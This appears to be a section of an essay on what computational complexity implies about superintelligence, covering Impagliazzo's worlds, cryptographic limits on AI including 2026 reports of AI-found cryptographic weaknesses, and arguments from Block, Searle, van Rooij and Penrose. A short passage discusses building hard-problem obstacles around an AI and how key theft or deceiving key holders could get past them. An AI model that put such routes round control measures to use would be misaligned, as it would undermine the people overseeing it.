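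Most codes in use today don't rely on NP-complete problems. RSA, which protects many websites, depends on the difficulty of factoring, which is probably not NP-hard. A fast factoring algorithm for ordinary computers could therefore exist even if P ≠ NP.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Russell Impagliazzo's five worlds are the main possibilities for how hard NP problems are on average and whether codes can be secure. He illustrated them with a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve. To embarrass him fully, the teacher must be able to show the class an answer that they can check.

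In Algorithmica, Gauss can solve any such problem. In Heuristica, there are problems too hard for Gauss, but the teacher would need about as long to find one as Gauss would need to solve it. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily find problems that defeat Gauss, but doesn't know the answers either. In Minicrypt, the teacher can make up a hard problem together with its answer. In Cryptomania, the teacher and a favourite pupil can agree, in front of the whole class, on a problem whose answer they both know but Gauss can't find.

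A superintelligence running on an ordinary computer would be in Gauss's position. The table assumes that "easy" also means fast in practice.

| World | What is true there | What an AI could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly | Find any proof or design that a program can check, and break any code based on a hard problem | Reliably find good results where no program can check them |
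| Heuristica | Hard instances exist but almost never turn up | Solve nearly all the NP problems it met, and break codes | Guarantee an answer to every instance |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on typical instances, but there are no one-way functions | Break codes, and predict most data that an efficient process generates | Solve the typical instances of those hard problems |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Read encrypted messages between people who have never shared a secret key | Break a good cipher whose users share a key, or forge a good digital signature |
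| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is secure | Use heuristics on problems that have structure | Read a well-encrypted message, even between strangers, without getting hold of a key |

The entry about prediction in Pessiland comes from a 1990 result by Impagliazzo and Levin. If there are no one-way functions, nobody can efficiently hide a pattern, so a learner can predict the output of a typical efficient process about as well as anyone could. This would make Pessiland surprisingly good for machine learning, though it would be bad for engineers and for anyone with secrets.

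Most cryptographers work on the assumption that we live in Cryptomania. A proof of P ≠ NP would exclude the P = NP version of Algorithmica and leave the other four worlds possible. None of those four rules out superintelligence. Even in Cryptomania, most hard instances may be ones that people made hard on purpose, a situation Fortnow calls Optiland.

### Codebreaking as a limit on superintelligence

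Codebreaking is the task where computational hardness is most likely to stop a superintelligence. The usual ways around NP-hardness don't work, because the cipher's designers choose hard instances and an approximate answer is worthless. With a good cipher, a key that has 255 of its 256 bits right produces the same kind of gibberish as a random key, so the output doesn't show that the key is close.

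The defender also chooses the size of the problem. If trying every key is the best method, each bit added to the key doubles the attacker's work. A machine that tested 10³⁰ keys a second would need almost 4 × 10³⁹ years to try every 256-bit key. A quantum computer could reduce the number of steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many.

This limit would apply to any intelligence, as long as the cipher has no shortcut. Nobody has proved that any cipher in common use lacks one. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many capable people have attacked it for years and failed. That is weaker evidence that a superintelligence would fail, because it would be unusually good at finding a shortcut if there was one.

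One kind of code, the *one-time pad*, doesn't depend on hardness. Two people share a random key as long as their message, use it to shift each letter by a random amount, and never use it again. An encrypted message of ten letters could then stand for any ten letters, and an eavesdropper can't work out which, however much thinking or computing they do. The code would be secure even in Algorithmica. It is rarely practical, because people have to exchange the long key safely in advance.

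An attacker who can't break a code can still steal the key, trick its owner or find a mistake in the software. Adams's proposal to build obstacles around AI out of hard problems is mathematically sound, but it would work only if the people and machines holding the keys were equally hard to attack.

### AI attacks on codes in 2026

AI models have begun to find shortcuts of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. HAWK belongs to *post-quantum cryptography*, schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA with Shor's algorithm. The model also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds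 to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Neither attack affected any system in use.

In November Anthropic shared a more general attack with outside cryptographers. It concerns *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest a given location is easy in two dimensions but seems very hard in hundreds, and several new post-quantum standards depend on related problems. Those standards use grids with extra algebraic structure to keep keys short. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of outside cryptographers, explains that a quantum computer could use this structure to solve some of these problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, about n to the power of log n. That is slightly more than polynomial and much less than exponential.

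At the sizes in use, the attack would take vastly more operations than earlier attacks that were already impractical. Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The attack's advantage appears as n, the size of each block of the grid, grows, but the main standards keep n at 256 and become more secure by adding blocks. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter at these sizes. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum codes, preferably in combinations that rest on different mathematical problems.

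Some of the results were good for defenders. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice code, and no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices. Some of its other theorems strengthen the case for codes based on unstructured lattices. Other researchers have used the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis to find slightly faster attacks for ordinary computers on structured lattices.

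The evidence on factoring is weaker. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that in September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number by coordinating computers, not by finding a new algorithm. RSA keys today usually have 617 digits. Factoring one would take tens of billions of times as much work, according to the standard formula for the best published method.

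More seriously, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government and have not published the methods or named the affected systems. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. US security agencies had said on 2 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

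If these weaknesses are as serious as the response suggests, AI has helped to show that some problems cryptographers had for years trusted to be hard are easier than they seemed. This would be compatible with P ≠ NP. It would also make today's codes a poor measure of what computational hardness could prevent a superintelligence from doing.

On 5 December there were still only rumours about which codes are affected. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes claims that a laboratory had broken RSA-2048, which uses 617-digit keys. Elon Musk said he had heard this from a few people, and Germany's information security agency said it was examining the claim. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common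 basis for codes, was at risk (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Prince is better informed than most, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed that RSA or elliptic curves are affected, or that anyone has a fast factoring algorithm for ordinary computers.

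## What complexity theory implies about minds

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a computer could have a mind. Most of the mathematics in that debate comes from *computability theory*, which studies what a computer can do with unlimited time and memory. Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that what a computer can do with a reasonable amount of both matters more. One of his main examples is a conversation machine that nobody could build.

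### The lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could chat for an hour without thinking. Its programmers write, in advance, a sensible reply to every message a person could type first, then to every message that could come next, and so on for an hour of conversation. The machine only has to look up the conversation so far in a table and print the stored reply.

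This machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a machine and tries to tell which it is. But Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produces it.

The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If the judge can send any of them, the table grows like this:

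| Messages from the judge | Replies the table must store |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10³⁰ |
| 2 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 3 | 10⁹⁰ |
| 4 | 10¹²⁰ |

Physicists estimate that the observable universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. The table would reach that limit by the judge's fourth message, after less than half a minute of talking at normal speed. Block responded to objections about size by saying that his argument only needed the machine to be logically possible. He added that it might be physically possible too, if matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible. But the physicists' limit doesn't depend on how finely matter can be divided.

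Aaronson points out that because the table is finite, a computer could in principle follow it, so computability theory can't show that machines will never converse like people. Anyone who believes machines never will has to claim that every program that could do so needs astronomical resources, for example memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. In 2011 Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this claim, and no hope of proving it when nobody could even prove P ≠ NP.

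There is now good evidence against it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. Judges picked Meta's Llama 3.1 as the human 56% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person. A more skilled judge with more time might have exposed the model, but its 405 billion parameters take up less than a terabyte, vastly less than Block's table would.

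### What efficient conversation shows about understanding

If a machine is too small to contain a complete table of replies, it must be doing something cleverer than looking them up. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how long a test must be to establish this. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters. Even if the universe could hold 10²⁰⁰ bits, a complete table could only cover texts of up to about 670 characters, or 140 words. By the same calculation, a table the size of Llama 3.1 could only cover about 43 characters.

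A judge can try only a few of the possible conversations, so a machine that passes the Turing test might have been lucky. Shieber borrows an answer from *interactive proofs*, in which a checker asks enough random questions that a false claim would almost certainly fail. If a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it responds sensibly in at least three quarters of k randomly chosen conversations is less than e^(−k/16). For 300 conversations, that probability is below one in 100 million.

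Real judges don't choose their questions at random, and a demonstrator can steer them towards topics the machine handles well. Shieber also claims only that Block's table is no longer a reason to doubt that a machine that passes is intelligent, not that he has proved it is.

Levesque's *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* goes further in a reply to the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined sitting in a room and using a rule book to answer messages in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. People outside would think he understood Chinese. Searle argued that he wouldn't understand it even if he memorized the whole book, so a computer that follows rules needn't understand anything either.

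Levesque asks what the book in Searle's Chinese room would have to contain. He replaces Chinese with a simpler task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every answer would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it can't exist. A short pamphlet would be enough if it had a table for adding single digits and instructions for carrying. Levesque argues that someone who memorizes the pamphlet has learned to add, even if they never find out that the symbols are numbers. He sees no physically possible way to get all the sums right without adding, and doubts that Chinese conversation is any easier to fake.

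Searle could accept all of this about addition. The person with the pamphlet can add but may not know what a number is, and a machine might likewise converse without knowing what its words mean. We can check that an unusual method is still addition because addition has an exact definition, but we have no such definition of understanding. So the size argument shows that a fluent machine has real skill with language, but not that it understands as people do.

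McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether a lookup table of replies would lack a mind. Suppose someone had a program that fully modelled a human mind. Another program could run it on every possible conversation and store its replies in a table. This would be an extreme case of computing results in advance, which programmers often do to speed up software. McDermott argues that if the original program had thoughts, we can't assume that the table has none.

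Block doubted that efficiency was enough for intelligence. A computer might imitate someone by calculating the movements of all the particles in their body. The work needn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, but Block thought such a machine arguably wouldn't be intelligent. Aaronson finds it extremely interesting that the difference between polynomial and exponential growth might separate minds from mere machinery, but he is reluctant to take a position.

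Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so its feasibility doesn't depend on whether Searle is right about machine understanding. A machine that greatly outperformed people in nearly every field would meet the definition even if it understood nothing.

### Whether human thinking must be tractable

Philosophers and economists often describe an ideally rational person as someone whose beliefs are consistent and who believes everything that follows from them. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak objected that no physical being could meet this standard. Checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent amounts to solving SAT. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one combination of true and false in the time light takes to cross a proton. It could not check all the combinations for 138 independent beliefs in 20 billion years.

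Cherniak proposed a weaker standard, on which a rational person draws some of the useful conclusions from their beliefs and removes some of the contradictions. The standard is sensible, but the example of 138 beliefs makes checking for contradictions look harder than it is. Trying every combination of true and false is the slowest method, and modern SAT solvers could check most realistic sets of that size almost instantly.

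Nobody can draw every conclusion from what they know. Aaronson takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, because 43 × 37 is 40² − 3². Far fewer could quickly name the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer contains the same information. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means being able to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. On this view, a superintelligence would know far more than we do, but it still wouldn't know many of the consequences of its knowledge.

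Iris van Rooij turned this reasoning into a rule for psychologists in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008). A theory of what the mind computes can be right only if a brain has the time and memory to compute it. The most common version of the rule requires that the computation take polynomial time. For example, a theory might propose that people always find the most probable explanation of what they see. Finding that explanation is NP-hard in general, so if P ≠ NP, the theory has to limit the situations it covers or propose that people solve an easier problem.

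Van Rooij thinks polynomial time is too strict a requirement and proposes *fixed-parameter tractability* instead. This allows running time to grow exponentially with some feature of the input, as long as that feature stays small in practice and running time grows only polynomially with the input's total size.

Vertex Cover is a standard example. Suppose we want to know whether some set of ten people includes at least one person from every pair of friends in a network. We pick any pair of friends, and at least one of them must be in the set. We try each in turn, cross off that person's friendships, and pick another pair from those that remain. After ten choices, there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases to check. With a million friendships, that takes about a billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. But if the set can have 50 people, the maximum number of cases grows about a trillionfold.

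*Tractability and the computational mind* describes several human abilities that break the polynomial-time rule but satisfy the looser fixed-parameter one. It also describes a case of social reasoning in which the tasks people find harder aren't the ones that are harder in theory. Applying the fixed-parameter rule still takes judgement, and *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) warns against treating every fixed-parameter method as efficient. If the exponential part grows too fast, the method is useless even for small values of the parameter.

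*Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) argues that an intractable theory can't be saved by saying that the brain uses heuristics, and recommends changing the theory. If people often miss the most probable explanation, then finding it isn't what their minds do, and the theory should describe what they do instead. This is a good rule for psychologists, but it doesn't prevent engineers from building a machine that usually finds a good explanation.

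*Intractability in Cognitive Science* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) presents intractability as a problem for the view that the mind is a machine. But if a theory requires people to solve intractable problems, the most likely explanation is that the theory is wrong. Intractability would count against the machine view only if there were evidence that people solve such problems efficiently.

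### Whether the same constraint applies to machines

Machines need tractable methods too, but they can take far more steps than brains can. With a million times as many steps, the Vertex Cover method can handle either a network with a million times as many friendships or a set with about 20 more people. A defender of the weak form of the intractability argument could point to the small gain in set size, but the gain in network size shows that a machine can also improve enormously on an NP-hard problem.

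The thesis is good news for anyone trying to build a human-level AI. If everything a human mind computes is tractable, a computer could run a program that computes the same things without having to solve NP-hard problems efficiently. The program might still be hard to find, as van Rooij argues in a later theorem about learning from data.

In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three proposals for how people think with limited resources: that the mind makes the best use of the resources it has, that it has a toolbox of simple rules suited to different situations, and that it consists of many specialized parts. They argue that all three only move the intractability from thinking to evolution, which would have had to find the right shortcuts, rules or parts.

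In a 1972 letter, Kurt Gödel predicted that mathematicians would prove it overwhelmingly unlikely for the laws of physics to form a human body from randomly distributed particles within geological time. Aaronson sees no reason to prefer Gödel's intuition to the consensus of biologists. Leslie Valiant has begun a theory of which behaviours can evolve in a polynomial number of generations, but it is still far from being able to calculate whether four billion years was enough for a brain to evolve. Evolution also didn't need to find the best possible toolbox, only a series of improvements that helped animals survive, so the difficulty of finding the best one doesn't show that human intelligence was a fluke.

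### How people do on NP-hard problems

People can't factor enormous numbers, and Aaronson points out that they presumably could if they were able to solve NP-hard problems in some way that computers can't. Psychologists have tested people directly on several other hard problems.

In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod asked people to draw the shortest tour they could through 10 or 20 points. Twenty points allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, but people's tours were usually only a few per cent longer than the shortest. Matthew Dry, Michael Lee and colleagues (2006) used maps with 10 to 120 points and found that drawing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of points. For comparison, a computer program that always picks the nearest unvisited point produces tours about 25 per cent longer than the shortest on large random maps.

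People probably do well at finding short tours because they can see the shape of the map. On a flat map, the shortest tour never crosses itself, and it visits the outermost points in their order around the edge. Daniel Acuña and Víctor Parada (2010) let 28 people attempt 28 maps as often as they liked, and told them the length of each tour. The participants' tours improved, and they tended to keep the connections that belonged to the shortest tour. After many attempts, though, they became worse at telling good connections from bad ones.

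People are impressively good at finding short tours through points on a flat map, but this doesn't suggest that the brain has an efficient method for NP-hard problems. The shortest tour is NP-hard to find but easy to approximate, and people's tours were usually not the shortest. Computers can do much better, and have found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that it is the shortest.

People do less well at packing a knapsack, where they can't see the solution in a picture. Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 volunteers sets of 10 to 12 items, each with a value and a weight, and four minutes to choose the most valuable selection within a weight limit. They measured difficulty by how many items someone has to choose correctly before a simple rule can complete the best selection. The rule repeatedly adds, of the items that still fit, the one with the most value per kilogram.

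Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, and there are three items:

| Item | Value | Weight | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 kg | 2 |
| B | 9 | 5 kg | 1.8 |
| C | 9 | 5 kg | 1.8 |

The rule takes A first, and then nothing else fits, so the total value is 12. If someone puts B in first, A no longer fits and the rule adds C, for a total of 18. This set has a difficulty of one because someone has to choose one item before the rule works.

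The volunteers found the best selection in a little over a third of their attempts, and less often on sets that were harder by this measure. Some found the best selection quickly but didn't seem to realize it. Complexity theory would predict this, because nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that a selection is the best.

In later experiments, Juan Pablo Franco, Murawski, Bossaerts and colleagues gave people small instances of the knapsack problem, the travelling salesman problem and satisfiability. People took longer and made more mistakes near the phase transitions, where random instances are also hardest for algorithms. So people tend to fail on the same kinds of instances as algorithms, but at much smaller sizes. A knapsack problem with 12 items has only 4,096 possible selections, which a laptop can easily check.

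Aaronson identified one human advantage in 2011. People can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes if each hole holds only one, but the SAT solvers of the time would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps because they couldn't detect the overall pattern. AI agents have since begun to detect such patterns, as Green and colleagues' agent did with the rooks on a chessboard.

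Aaronson also considered whether people might be hard to imitate at something unrelated to NP-complete problems, such as painting or poetry. In that case, no efficient program could even recognize great art, because if one could, composing great art would be a problem in NP.

### Penrose and what computers can't do at all

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose makes the much stronger claim that no computer could match human mathematical understanding, however long it ran. His argument, which develops one by the philosopher John Lucas, relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A *formal system* is a fixed set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply. Gödel showed that if such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it can't prove its own consistency. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that the system is consistent, so they can do something that a computer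 following its rules can't.

The argument is weakest in assuming that mathematicians can simply see that a system is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his own system until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. A computer also doesn't have to be a consistent formal system, because it can make and correct mistakes as people do.

Block's table raises another difficulty, because a mathematician says only a finite number of things in a lifetime, and some table contains all of them. Penrose considered a version of this objection in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) and answered that a computer without understanding might produce the right statements by chance, but that the odds against this were enormous. Aaronson replies that this answer gives up the claim that no computer could produce them. Penrose would instead have to argue that a computer would need impossibly large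 resources, and Gödel's theorem is not about resources.

Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) restates the Gödel argument and adds Penrose's suggestion that the brain may use quantum processes. Ordinary quantum mechanics wouldn't be enough to support the argument, because a conventional computer can simulate a quantum computer given enough time. Penrose therefore needs new physics that no computer can simulate, and nobody has found any.

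Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem doesn't depend on P versus NP. A computer can solve any problem in NP by trying every possible solution, so P versus NP is only about how long solving it takes. Gödel's theorem concerns things that a formal system can't prove in any amount of time. Even if P = NP, a consistent system couldn't prove its own consistency. And if Penrose were right, people would have an ability that computers lack, whether or not P = NP.

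### Wiedermann's hierarchy of minds

In 2012 the Czech computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used computability theory to argue against superintelligence. He models a mind as a system that interacts with the world and keeps changing, with no single program determining all the changes in advance. In theory, such systems can do things that no ordinary computer can. Wiedermann arranges them in an infinite hierarchy and defines a superintelligence as any system above the human level.

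Wiedermann places the upper limit of human-level intelligence at a class called Σ₂, which contains problems that no computer can solve. One such problem is deciding whether a given program stops on only finitely many inputs. To confirm that it does, we would have to know that beyond some point it runs forever on every input, which we could not establish by watching it run. Wiedermann concludes that even exponential growth in computing power would not be enough to reach superintelligence.

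Wiedermann's conclusion follows only because his definition is so demanding. People can't reliably solve the problems in Σ₂ either, and a machine can be much better than people at science, engineering and chess without solving them. Chalmers's point about mice and Einstein applies here too. Wiedermann's systems also exceed ordinary computers only if they can keep changing without limit, whereas a finite table could reproduce everything a person does in a lifetime.

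Wiedermann's argument doesn't depend on P versus NP either, because all of NP lies below the levels where he draws his line. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would be extremely useful, but it wouldn't change any mind's place in his hierarchy.
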